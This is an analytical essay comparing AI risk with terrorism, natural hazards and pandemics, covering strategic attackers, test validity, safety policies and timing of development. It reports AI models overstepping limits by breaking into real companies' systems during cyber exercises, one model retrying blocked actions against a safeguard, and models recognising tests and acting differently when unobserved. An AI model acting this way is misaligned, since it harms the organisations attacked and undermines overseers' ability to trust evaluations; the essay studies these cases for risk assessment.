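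For this reason, Zhuang and Bier advise defenders to make their defences public in most cases. They also found that protecting individual targets becomes less worthwhile as the number of targets grows, because the attacker has more alternatives. This strengthens the case for spending instead on protection against natural disasters, or on measures that help against both disasters and attacks. Writing after Hurricane Katrina, they suggested that the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) may have overemphasised terrorism. They made an exception for intelligence work and border security, which can stop an attacker whatever the target. They meant the model to give qualitative lessons, since its inputs are hard to estimate.

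### The dispute over bioterrorism estimates

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) used a method designed for accidents at nuclear power plants to assess the risk from 28 biological agents. Experts estimated the probabilities of the choices terrorists would make, such as which agent to use, and a computer combined them with the probabilities of what would happen next.

The US National Research Council reviewed this assessment in 2008 and advised the government not to base decisions on it until DHS had corrected it. The reviewers accepted that random variables are appropriate for natural disasters, but thought it a fundamental mistake to represent terrorists' decisions only in this way. They wrote that the probability that an adversary chooses a particular action "should be an output of analysis, not an input". In the two-site example, an analyst would use what the attacker wants and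 can see to work out that a barrier at A makes an attack on B more likely. The reviewers' verdict also rested on mathematical errors they found in the assessment.

DHS (2008) replied with a poll of seven experts on risk and a note by the researchers Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt. Five of the experts agreed that probabilistic methods are useful for assessing terrorism risk. The other two, including Vicki Bier, had reservations about using these methods alone, and wanted to supplement rather than replace them. Ezell and von Winterfeldt argued that analysts can estimate the probability of an attack given the present defences, then estimate it again when the defences change. For example, equipping airliners against missiles would deter some groups from trying to shoot them down, and analysts can include that effect.

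The poll was weaker support for DHS than it looks, because it asked about probabilistic methods in general and some of the experts may not have known the 2006 assessment. The two sides also disagreed less than their tone suggests, since the reviewers had objected to using only experts' probabilities. Re-estimating the probabilities after building the barrier gives the right answer in the two-site example, but only if the analyst considers why the attacker chose A, which is most of what the reviewers were asking for.

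Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argued that new estimates may not be enough, because an estimate can change what the attacker does. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who has seen the ranking might avoid the top two, expecting defenders to be ready for them, and the bottom two, expecting them to fail. The middle attack then becomes the most likely, which makes the ranking wrong. A less confident attacker might try whatever the experts thought most likely to succeed, which would make any ranking come true, even a random one.

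Keeping the estimates secret does not solve the problem if the attacker can learn things that the defender doesn't know. In Brown and Cox's main example, the attacker can make only one attempt, using either attack A, which has a 30% chance of succeeding, or attack B, which has a 60% chance. With no defence, a successful attack kills a million people. The defender can protect heavily against B, which cuts the deaths from a successful B to 100,000, or partly against both, which cuts the deaths from a successful attack of either kind to 200,000. The best defence depends on what the attacker can find out beforehand.

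| What the attacker can find out | Expected deaths, heavy protection against B | Expected deaths, partial protection against both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each would work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Brown and Cox work out the middle case, in which protecting against both saves 576,000 lives on average and protecting against B alone saves 540,000. The other rows follow from the same figures. A defender who doesn't know which row applies can choose the option with the less severe worst case, as Brown and Cox recommend. That option is partial protection against both, but it leads to 60,000 extra deaths on average if the attacker can't find out anything more.

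Past success rates can mislead defenders too. In another of Brown and Cox's invented cases, type B attacks work better than type A for both elite attackers (91% succeed, compared with 50%) and ordinary ones (10%, compared with 5%). Yet 46% of all type A attacks have succeeded and only 11% of type B, because elite attackers have nearly always used A. A defender who relied on the overall rates would strengthen the defences against A, which would push both groups towards the method that works better for them.

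*Acts of Nature and Potential Acts of Terrorists* (2005) argues that if nobody can know every possible terrorist act in advance, nobody can assign probabilities to the known ones. This seems too strong. Forecasters can set aside some probability for attacks that nobody has thought of, though they will have little idea how much to set aside.

### Indifferent, evolving and strategic hazards

Floods, eruptions and asteroids are indifferent hazards, which don't adjust to get around a defence. An evolving hazard adjusts without foresight. For example, when a drug kills most of the bacteria in a patient, the resistant ones survive and multiply. A strategic hazard is an agent that can anticipate a defence, so it may change its plans before the defence is in place.

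Misuse of AI is strategic because the people responsible can adapt to defences. As in the two-site problem, an attacker refused help by one company's AI system can try another company's. Counting the dangerous requests that a system refuses therefore overstates how much harm the refusals prevent. Zhuang and Bier's exception for intelligence work also applies, since such work can stop an attacker whichever system they use.

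The hazards behind most AI accidents do not respond to defences. Fixing a programming error does not make it move to another part of the software, so the safety methods engineers use for power plants suit such errors well. People may still react to the repair, for instance by trusting the system with more important work.

Misalignment could belong in any of these categories. The agent that went round in circles collecting points in a racing game was not responding to anyone's defences. Training can make misalignment more like an evolving hazard. If developers penalise only the bad behaviour they detect, training may leave the behaviour they miss. The result could look like deliberate concealment even if the system never planned to hide anything. Misalignment would be strategic if a system understood the checks on it, had an aim that they obstructed, and chose its behaviour accordingly.

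### How present AI systems respond to tests and safeguards

Some AI systems can recognise at least some tests. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, a document on the model's safety, reports more signs that the model recognises when it is being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

An AI model can recognise a test without planning around it. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems. All four happened during cybersecurity exercises in which a model had to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

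Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless because they kept pursuing the task even when this could do harm. It also found their reasoning biased, since they tended to explain away evidence that the systems they were attacking were real. It found no attempt at concealment, no coordination between models and no aim beyond completing the exercise.

The finding on concealment warrants caution because Anthropic was assessing its own products, and because successful concealment would be harder to find than recklessness. However, Anthropic has given the evaluation organisation METR wide access for an independent investigation. The company also searched about 481 million records of its models' activity, starting with traces such as web addresses, which don't depend on a model reporting its actions honestly. It found no other incident as serious, though an earlier, smaller search had missed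 one of the four incidents.

The models behaved quite differently. Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation. When researchers reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the setting was real, it mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. It was also more likely to admit that it might have done harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. This suggests some sensitivity to an audience, which no natural hazard has, but falls far short of a plan to deceive anyone. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that it had no permission, it went ahead with the attack much less often.

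Anthropic also did a limited number of reruns with one of its ordinary safeguards running. Mythos 5 often responded to a block by trying something similar, which the safeguard blocked again, while Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real target. So at least one model adapts to obstacles during a task. None of the four incidents shows a model planning against the people who oversee it. On this evidence, present systems can be strategic about completing a task, but the case that they strategically oppose their developers is weak.

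In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view of Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one, rather than because of their training or safeguards. This reassurance weakens as models improve. The review was also fairly light, since it relied entirely on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could veto the review, though it removed nothing.

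### What a clean test record is worth

People who test an AI system might have to consider whether it behaves better during tests than it does in use. Engineers who test a new bridge by driving loaded lorries over it don't have to consider this.

Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that a system is dangerous. Each test has a 10% chance of exposing a dangerous system, and a safe system always passes. If the system can't recognise tests, a dangerous one has a 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, chance of passing 50 in a row. After 50 passes, the chance that the system is dangerous falls to about 1 in 1,750.

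Now suppose that a dangerous system has a one in five chance of being able to recognise all tests of this type, and that it would behave well whenever it did. The probability that a dangerous system passes all 50 tests is then

$$0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.9^{50} \approx 0.204$$

Passing 50 tests lowers the chance that the system is dangerous from 1 in 10 to about 1 in 45, but repeating the same type of test soon stops helping. Another 950 passes would lower the chance only to 1 in 46, because almost any dangerous system that had passed the first 50 would be one that recognises the tests.

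The calculation assumes that a system behaves better when it recognises a test, but it can also behave worse. Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident and ran several models through it. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. They might behave better in a real setting, in which case the test exaggerates the danger, or they might mistake a real setting for a simulation, as Mythos 5 seems to have done. The test can't distinguish between these possibilities.

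Additional tests are therefore most useful when they differ from earlier ones. Evidence that doesn't depend on whether a system recognises a test is also valuable, such as records of ordinary use and limits on what a system can reach. Zhuang and Bier's advice to publicise defences makes sense for such limits, which still work when everyone knows about them, but publicising a test could make it less informative.

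A measure is also more trustworthy if developers have not trained systems to do well on it. Anthropic scored its models for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, and the two newer models about 1.7 and 1.6. The company had not been tracking this behaviour closely before it investigated the incidents, so the improvement probably did not come from training on this measure. However, the scores come from simulations, which the models might recognise.

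### Mistaking a fault for an opponent

Some AI failures are ordinary accidents, and it is a mistake to treat them as an opponent's moves. The configuration error behind the four Anthropic incidents was one such accident. Anthropic's tests before release had not warned of such serious misbehaviour, but they had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no legitimate solution. That gap is a simpler explanation for the lack of warning than the models hiding their misbehaviour. Anthropic also found that one of its monitors would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, but it found no sign that the model had been trying to get past a monitor.

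Someone who treats every system as an opponent can end up unable to learn from tests. If they take a failure as proof that a system is dangerous and a pass as proof that it is cunning, there is no point in running the test. A pass is evidence of danger only if a dangerous system is more likely to pass than a safe one. In the calculation above, a safe system always passes, so a dangerous system can at most be equally likely to pass. A pass may then be weak evidence of safety or no evidence either way, but it can't be evidence of danger.

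Treating a fault as an opponent can also waste resources. In the two-site example, dividing the barrier equally is right against the attacker, but against the flood it leaves a yearly loss of 5 million dollars instead of 1 million. If the government isn't sure which hazard it faces, let *p* be the probability that it is the attacker. Protecting only A gives an expected loss, in millions of dollars, of

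$$(1-p)\times 1 + p\times 10 = 1 + 9p$$

while dividing the barrier always gives a loss of 5. Concentrating on A is therefore better unless *p* is above 4/9, or about 44%. The threshold would be different with other numbers, and much lower if an attacker could do far more damage than a flood. But a remote possibility of an opponent isn't always enough to justify planning as if there were one.

Developers can look for signs of adaptation by changing a safeguard and tracking which failures become more or less common. Repairing an ordinary fault should make that failure rarer and leave the others about as common as before. If failures increase in places that the new safeguard doesn't cover, something may be adapting to it. A change that begins as soon as a system has read about the safeguard, before anyone has switched it on, would point to planning rather than evolution. Failures can also increase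 elsewhere for other reasons, such as people using the system more for other work, so developers should compare failures per task instead of the total number.

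## Pandemics: contagion, evolution and design

Pandemics have more in common with AI risk than any other natural hazard does. Pathogens evolve and copy themselves, and an outbreak can spread around the world from one infected person. The Statement on AI Risk listed pandemics alongside AI as a priority, but it didn't mention these similarities.

### Why delay is expensive

An asteroid gets harder to deflect as it approaches, but it doesn't get any bigger. An outbreak does. If the number of cases doubles every *d* days, then *N*₀ cases grow after *t* days to

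$$N(t) = N_0 \times 2^{t/d}$$

Suppose a town has 10 cases, the number doubles every three days, and health workers can trace and isolate up to 1,000 cases. They can still stop the outbreak after 18 days, when there are 640 cases, but not after 21 days, when there are 1,280. After 30 days there are 10,240.

The early stages also look harmless. If cases doubled every three days and nothing slowed the spread, a single case would become 8 billion in 99 days. Halfway through, there would be only about 93,000 cases.

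Some AI risks could grow by spreading, as a pandemic does. Someone who finds a way around an AI model's safeguards can post it online, and thousands of people in other countries can use it the same day. Someone who steals a model can copy it for almost nothing, however much it cost to train. Other risks, such as a fault in software that only one factory uses, don't spread.

An AI system that copied itself from computer to computer would be the closest match to a virus. But a virus reproduces using its host's cells, while a large AI model needs expensive chips and electricity, which somebody has to pay for, knowingly or not. Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, treated the ability to replicate and adapt without help as a reason for stronger safeguards. According to the list of changes in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company decided a year later that this ability,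 at the level it had first considered, did not require them. Under the 2024 version, reaching that level would instead prompt further tests and speed up work on stronger safeguards.

### What early 2020 says about governments

In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020), the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna asked what COVID-19 implied for a future in which AI advances gradually. "Slow" here means that the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. By comparison, at 3% annual growth, one doubling takes more than 20 years.

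Slow AI development should give people time to learn from weaker systems, act on warning signs and agree that there is a problem. Krakovna argues that COVID-19 offered the same opportunities and most institutions wasted them. The SARS epidemic had given them practice, but its lessons did not carry over well to COVID-19, which also spread through people without symptoms. Western countries had at least a month's warning while the virus was spreading in China, yet most did not stock up on protective equipment or expand testing. As late as March 2020, people were dismissing the virus as "just like the flu". Krakovna concludes that, without better institutions, slow AI development might not be much safer than a sudden jump.

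This is one of the better comparisons between AI and a natural hazard. It is about how governments respond to a growing threat, so it doesn't depend on AI behaving like a virus, and many of the same governments would have to respond to AI.

The difference in speed weakens the comparison, though. Many Western governments ordered lockdowns about two months after China closed off Wuhan. If cases double every three days, 60 days is 20 doublings, or about a millionfold increase. For a problem that develops over several years, a response within two months would be very good. But full hospitals forced governments to decide quickly in 2020, and a slower problem might never force a quick decision.

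### Shumer's essay

In February 2026 Matt Shumer, who runs an AI company, published an essay that was read more than 70 million times, according to *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay* (Pavón). In the shortened version, *Something big is happening in AI* (2026), Shumer asks readers to remember February 2020, when a person stockpiling toilet paper seemed eccentric. He thinks AI is now in the "this seems overblown" phase of something much bigger than COVID-19.

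The essay is mainly about jobs. Shumer describes telling an AI system to build an app, leaving for four hours and coming back to finished work. Shumer expects lawyers, accountants and other office workers to have the same experience within a few years. Even if this is entirely right, it is not evidence about extinction.

The comparison with February 2020 also relies on hindsight. People remember that alarm because it turned out to be justified. If people at first dismiss nine out of ten true alarms and nine out of ten false ones, an alarm that sounds overblown is no more or less likely to be true. The case for taking COVID-19 seriously in February 2020 came from patients in Chinese hospitals, whereas Shumer's evidence, as Pavón points out, is almost entirely personal.

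Pavón also objects that COVID-19 was indifferent to human institutions, whereas markets, regulations and companies' slow purchasing decisions affect how AI spreads. This difference is real but easy to exaggerate, because the number of people the virus killed depended heavily on what institutions did. Pavón adds that nobody needed a long essay to be convinced that COVID-19 was real, but this doesn't fit Krakovna's account of how long people took to agree about it.

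Chilson and Frazier (2026) argue in *Something big is happening in AI*, a reply to Shumer, that AI is not "a storm or an epidemic that we need to hunker down and wait out" but a tool that anyone can direct. Shumer's own advice supports them, since he recommends experimenting with AI for an hour a day, whereas people prepared for COVID-19 by trying to avoid the virus. They also object that opening with a pandemic is bound to frighten people. It probably is, but a frightening comparison can still be accurate. AI's usefulness as a tool also doesn't show that it is safe, because one person's use of it can harm others.

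### Where the growth comes from

Coogan, in *AI Is Not Covid*, makes a mathematical objection to Shumer. Infections can't grow exponentially for long, because the virus runs out of people to infect. In the simplest model, if *I* people have had the virus and *K* people can catch it, the number grows at the rate

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = rI\left(1-\frac{I}{K}\right)$$

While *I* is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is exponential. As *I* approaches *K*, growth slows to a stop, which gives an S-shaped (logistic) curve. Coogan expects AI to change society through a series of such curves, with bottlenecks and time to adjust, and expects the effects to be uneven because, for example, patients still want a human surgeon.

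The objection is right about COVID-19, although the real epidemic came in waves rather than one smooth curve. It is weaker for AI. For a virus, *K* is at most about 8 billion, but nobody knows the equivalent limit for AI, and Coogan thinks the energy supply leaves room for much more growth. The early part of a logistic curve also looks just like an exponential one, so AI's growth so far can't show how close the limit is.

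The two kinds of growth also have different causes. The term *rI* is there because infected people infect others. AI models become more capable because companies spend money on chips, data and researchers, not because more people use the models. There is some feedback, since customers' payments help to fund the next model, but investors can decide to stop paying, whereas a virus doesn't need funding to spread.

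This makes forecasting harder and control easier. Epidemiologists can estimate next week's cases from this week's, while forecasting AI capability also requires forecasting spending and new ideas. But slowing an epidemic can require billions of people to change their behaviour. Shumer writes that "a few hundred researchers at a handful of companies" are shaping AI's future. If that is even roughly true, a government that wants to slow development of the most advanced AI has far fewer people to deal with.

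The growth would become more like transmission if AI systems did the research that produces better AI systems. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) estimates a more than 60% chance that AI research will happen without any human involvement by the end of 2028. Anthropic, which Clark co-founded, has tried to define in its policy when such a feedback loop has begun. The main test is whether AI progress has doubled in speed, or is expected to, plausibly because of automated research. In Anthropic's example, more computing power and better methods would normally combine to produce a ninefold gain in a year. At twice the speed, the ninefold gain would happen twice in a year, making it 81-fold.

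A doubling in speed doesn't by itself mean that progress will keep getting faster, so the policy also requires that further acceleration seem likely. Under a July 2026 revision, the threshold would not be met if AI tools made research much faster but something else slowed it down, leaving overall progress steady. Contagion-like growth requires each improvement to speed up the next, which may not happen even if AI does a lot of research.

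### Natural and designed pathogens

Pathogens can be natural or designed, so pandemics can show how far evidence from natural hazards applies to designed ones. Much of it applies once an outbreak has begun, because travellers carry an infection across borders in the same way wherever it came from. *Assessing Global Pandemic Risks from Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Tieman, Oliboni and Campos, 2025) uses travel data to model how outbreaks spread between countries in their early stages, and includes both natural outbreaks and laboratory leaks.

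Natural pandemics are a less reliable guide to how often outbreaks will start, and how bad they could get, once people can design pathogens. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues exclude human-made risks from their bound on natural extinction, and designed pathogens show why. Evolution favours pathogens that spread. Killing people is at most a side effect, and a strain that kills its hosts quickly may spread less because of it. Somebody who wants to cause harm has a different aim, so the pathogens that have evolved so far aren't a fair sample of what people might try to make.

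Cosmic rays put a limit on the danger from particle accelerators, but no natural process does the same for designed pathogens. This doesn't show that the risk is high, because creating one may be too difficult for almost everyone who would want to.

*Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* collects estimates. The first two rows below come from an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford, and the third comes from Ord.

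| Outcome | Natural pandemic | Engineered pandemic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than a billion deaths by 2100 | 5% | 10% | 2 |
| Human extinction by 2100 | 0.05% | 2% | 40 |
| Existential catastrophe within 100 years | 0.01% | 3% | 300 |

In the survey, the gap between natural and engineered pandemics is much wider for extinction than for a billion deaths. This makes sense if respondents think only deliberate design is likely to produce the very worst outcomes. But the survey's figures are judgements, and ÓhÉigeartaigh says researchers must often rely on judgement for unprecedented developments.

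We can instead build some estimates from separate numbers, which lets critics see which one they dispute. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* starts with a detailed study that put the chance of an accident in American research on potentially pandemic pathogens causing a global pandemic at between 0.002% and 0.1% a year. It doubles this to include deliberate misuse, then multiplies by four on the assumption that a quarter of the research happens in the United States. The result is 0.016% to 0.8% a year, or 1.6% to 55% over a century. This range is still very wide, and it is for the chance of a pandemic, not of extinction.

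AI could change some of those numbers. One threshold in Anthropic's policy covers AI systems that could replace the scarce experts a well-funded group would otherwise need to develop new biological or chemical weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. An estimate based on such experts staying scarce could become too low even if nothing in nature changes.

### Manheim's doubts about the natural record

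The historical record may be a poor guide even to natural pandemics. Manheim (2018), in *Questioning estimates of natural pandemic risk*, criticises analysts who found hardly any of the very worst natural pandemics in the record and inferred that they are rare. Manheim's main objections are that the record suffers from selection biases and that the underlying risk changes over time.

Some bias is plausible, since an epidemic that destroyed a people without writing might leave no trace. That bias would come from missing records and doesn't depend on the anthropic shadow. The second objection seems more important. Kenny (2021) writes in *Are We Entering a New Age of Pandemics?* that even the most inefficient early farming supported ten or twenty times as many people per square mile as nomadic life. Infections depend on people being numerous and close together, so a pandemic could hardly have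 happened during most of the 200,000 years that humans have survived.

Recent estimates of pandemic risk depend heavily on the method. *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential (2023)* used simulations to put the chance of an event as deadly as COVID-19 at 2–3% a year, or once in 33 to 50 years rather than once a century. *Natural Spillover Risk and Disease Outbreaks*, by contrast, criticizes a much-cited estimate that viral outbreaks have killed an average of 3.3 million people a year since 1918. Including the 1918 influenza pandemic, which happened before antibiotics, raises that average almost tenfold, so a single pandemic can change the estimate more than decades of ordinary data.

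Manheim's argument concerns disasters that kill tens or hundreds of millions of people, so it doesn't overturn the bound on extinction. For natural disease to have more than a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of causing extinction, modern life would still need to have raised the risk at least 14 to 870 times. But the argument does mean that anyone who ranks natural pandemics far below AI should say whether they are ranking extinction risk. Both objections would also apply to a record of AI accidents, which would cover only a few years and systems that have changed a great deal.

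### Safety levels borrowed from laboratories

US laboratories that handle dangerous microbes follow four biosafety levels. The lowest requires little more than ordinary hygiene, while the highest, for microbes such as Ebola, requires airtight suits or sealed cabinets. When Anthropic announced its first safety policy in September 2023, it said it had loosely modelled its AI safety levels on this system, with stricter safeguards for more capable models. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, the company also committed to pausing if it couldn't put those safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

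The biosafety system depends on laboratories knowing what they are handling and which precautions work. AI developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, and a model that fails a test may pass when prompted better. In 2024, Anthropic reported that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. By February 2026, the company found it "increasingly difficult" to rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and said that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like.

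The policy has gradually moved away from the laboratory model. Since October 2024, the levels have referred only to sets of safeguards, not to models. In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define tests for the next level in advance, because dangerous abilities don't naturally come in discrete levels. Since February 2026, the policy has set out what a developer should be able to argue convincingly about the risk, instead of listing the controls that future models will need, a method the company now calls "overly rigid". The levels remain as names for the safeguards on current models.

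These changes make the policy fit AI better but harder to enforce, because it is harder for an inspector to judge whether an argument is convincing than to check whether a laboratory has an airlock. Anthropic accepts that developers may disagree about what counts as good enough, and recommends that outside bodies decide.

The biggest change in 2026 was that Anthropic began to separate the measures it plans to take on its own from more ambitious ones it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the world could end up less safe. Biosafety has no equivalent, because a laboratory must maintain containment even if a rival abroad does not.

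Suppose five developers each create a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe, so the total is about 5%. If one stops, the total falls to about 4%. Its pause would make the world less safe only if losing its safety research and influence raised the combined risk from the other four by more than a quarter. That could happen, but it isn't obvious that it would, and a company that wants to keep selling its models has an interest in believing it. The policy does say that Anthropic would delay if it had a clear lead or if all its closest competitors had strong safeguards, and that it might pause in other cases.

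### Watching for outbreaks

Public health agencies also watch for unusual cases, report them and warn other countries. Proposals for AI incident reporting copy this approach. A California law, SB 53, requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious safety incidents to the state.

A company can run something similar internally. In 2024, Anthropic described plans to have simple AI models scan conversations and pass suspicious ones to a more advanced model. If this revealed a new way around the safeguards, the company would close the gap, or change the model's instructions until it could, and share information about the threat with partners. These steps are quite similar to how health authorities find a case, isolate it and warn neighbours.

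An AI failure is in some ways easier to trace and fix than a disease outbreak. Epidemiologists have to work out from interviews who met whom, whereas Anthropic could search hundreds of millions of records after its models broke into outside systems. A developer can also repair every copy of a model that it runs itself far faster than any country can vaccinate its population, but it can't repair copies that other people have downloaded.

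Surveillance works when a hazard produces small, recognisable cases before large ones. Attempts to get around safeguards often produce such cases, but a single attack on a power grid might not, and an AI system that deliberately behaved well until it could do serious harm would produce none. Misbehaving AI agents also have no common set of symptoms, so companies have to agree on what an incident is before they can usefully count incidents.

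Reporting can harm whoever does it. After South Africa reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, many countries banned travellers from southern Africa. Krakovna later commented that Canada and the United Kingdom introduced travel bans when the variant was already spreading at home, so the bans would do little good. A company that reports an incident likewise risks bad publicity that a quieter competitor avoids, which is a good argument for making reports compulsory.

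### Does a disaster lead to lasting preparation?

Some people hope that a moderate AI disaster would frighten governments into preventing a worse one. In *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, several of the policymakers interviewed described governance as reactive, with better systems coming only after a disaster. One cited the United States, which rethought threats to the country only after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Another, who worked on AI policy, was unsure what the response to a major international AI crisis would be.

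COVID-19 gives this hope limited support. Krakovna later commented that governments generally reacted faster to Omicron than to the original virus, and took this as a sign that institutions can improve with practice, at least when a warning resembles earlier ones. A government that had seen AI used for fraud might therefore get better at dealing with fraud, but be no better prepared for an AI system that deceived its developers. *Lessons from COVID-19 for GCR governance* (Rietveld, Hobson and colleagues, 2024) treats the transfer of lessons from the pandemic to risks from new technologies as a question that still needs research.

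Paying for preparation is another problem. Sharma and colleagues, in *Investing in Pandemic Prevention, Preparedness, and Response*, write that analysts called pandemics a "neglected dimension" of global security even before COVID-19, because of persistent underfunding. Expert panels called for large increases during the pandemic, but those calls did not guarantee funding for the years after it. If an event as deadly as COVID-19 has a 2–3% chance of happening each year, a government that serves five years has an 86–90% chance of leaving office without seeing one, and so with no visible benefit from the preparations it paid for.

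### Plans and profits

A virus can evolve resistance to a drug, but it can't find out about a drug in development and prepare for it. An AI system that understood its developers' plans might prepare for them, so lessons from pandemics are least useful for dealing with strategic opponents.

AI companies compete to release stronger models because customers want them, whereas nobody makes money by releasing a stronger virus every year. Officials trying to slow AI would face opposition from people who want the product. Officials trying to contain an outbreak may face resistance to closing shops and schools, but hardly anyone wants the virus itself to spread.

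But the companies can also decide to stop. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk from AI depends on the choices of the people who build and govern it, so building AI is not like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. According to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

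## A risk that people build: benefits, choice and timing

A common objection to comparing AI risk with asteroid risk is that people choose to build AI, whereas the most they can do about an approaching asteroid is try to deflect it. An AI system exists only because identifiable people bought the chips, hired the researchers and started the training run. Anthropic, for example, could pause its releases because it makes the models.

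On the day the Statement on AI Risk appeared, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) objected in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the future of AI, perhaps more than that of pandemics, nuclear war or climate change, is "fundamentally within our collective control". They argued that if the company leaders who signed the statement believed existing systems or their immediate successors could kill everyone, the leaders should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to national governments. If the leaders thought the danger was further off, the paper argued, other harms from AI were more urgent.

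The second part of this argument is weak because a distant danger can still require early preparation, as Russell's example of an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069 shows. The first part is stronger, because someone who thinks their product might soon kill everybody needs a very good reason to keep making it. Companies usually cite competition.

### Why a chosen risk can be hard to avoid

Suppose two companies can each race to build advanced AI or pause. Each values its survival at 100 units. The market is worth another 20 units. A company that races alone gets all of it, and if both make the same choice, they split it equally. The chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing is 10% if both race, 8% if one does and 2% if neither does. The table shows what a company can expect from each choice.

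| | The other company races | The other company pauses |
|---|---|---|
| It races | 0.90 × 110 = 99 | 0.92 × 120 = 110.4 |
| It pauses | 0.92 × 100 = 92 | 0.98 × 110 = 107.8 |

Each company does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and each expects 99 units. If both had paused, each would have expected 107.8. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A government could solve it by penalizing racing. A penalty above 2.6 units would make pausing worthwhile for a company that expected its rival to pause, and a penalty above 7 would make it worthwhile whatever the rival did.

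The result also depends on how dangerous the companies think AI is. If a single company racing created a 20% risk, racing while the other paused would be worth only 96 units, less than the 107.8 from a joint pause. Each company would then prefer to pause if it trusted the other to do the same, and the main problem would be checking that the other had paused.

So Lazar and colleagues can be right about collective control even if no single company controls what happens. But competition doesn't free a company from responsibility. In the example, a company that joins a rival in racing raises the risk to everyone from 8% to 10%, including people who get no share of the market.

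OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, the company said that a central system could now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The pause is good evidence that a leading developer can briefly interrupt its work without waiting for its rivals. It is much weaker evidence that one would stop for a year, because eleven days required a much smaller sacrifice and OpenAI itself decided when to resume.

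People also can't always predict what the things they choose to build will do. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) gives the example of Castle Bravo, an American test of a thermonuclear bomb in 1954. The bomb's designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15. More than a thousand people suffered serious exposure to radiation.

### State risk and step risk

If people can choose when to build advanced AI, they need to know whether waiting would make them safer. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes state risks, which accumulate for as long as a situation lasts, from step risks, which come from going through a particular change and mostly do not depend on how long one waits. Bostrom's example of a step risk is crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast does not halve the danger.

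Asteroids are a state risk. If a kilometre-wide asteroid hits Earth every 700,000 years on average, the chance of an impact is 1 in 70,000 over ten years and 1 in 35,000 over twenty. Waiting only adds exposure unless people use the time to find asteroids and prepare to deflect them.

Delay can work the other way for a step risk. Suppose that building superintelligence today would carry a 20% chance of extinction, and that safety research lowers this by a tenth each year. After ten years the risk would be

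$$20\% \times 0.9^{10} \approx 7\%$$

The ten-year delay lowers the risk from AI by 13 percentage points, while the risk of natural extinction, which is probably below 1 in 87,000 a year, would add at most about 0.01 percentage points over the same period.

Waiting eventually stops being worthwhile, because there is less and less AI risk left to remove. Let *h* be the yearly background risk and *R* the risk of the step at time *t*. The chance of surviving both is

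$$e^{-ht}\,(1-R)$$

If *R* falls at a yearly rate *g*, this chance is highest when

$$\frac{gR}{1-R} = h$$

The left side is the benefit of waiting a little longer and the right side is the harm. If the AI risk falls by a tenth each year, *g* is about 0.105. With a background risk of 1 in 87,000 a year, the best delay is 71 years, which leaves an AI risk of about 0.01%. If war, engineered diseases and other human-made dangers raise the background risk to 1 in 1,000 a year, the best delay is 29 years and the remaining AI risk is 0.9%.

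These long delays depend on the assumption that safety research keeps succeeding at the same rate for decades. If it made no progress, waiting would add background risk without reducing AI risk. A pause could even increase AI risk if only careful developers observed it.

AI is only partly a step risk. Misuse is closer to a state risk, because each year that dangerous systems are available gives people another chance to misuse them. There may also be many steps instead of one. If developers released twenty increasingly capable models, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be about 18%. Delaying the first release would help little unless people learned something that made the later models safer.

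### Surgery for a fatal condition

Some people compare building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, rejects this comparison and instead likens it to a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease. Without the operation, the patient faces a small risk of death every day, which adds up over time (a state risk). The operation itself might kill them (a step risk), but if they survive, they can expect many more years in better health.

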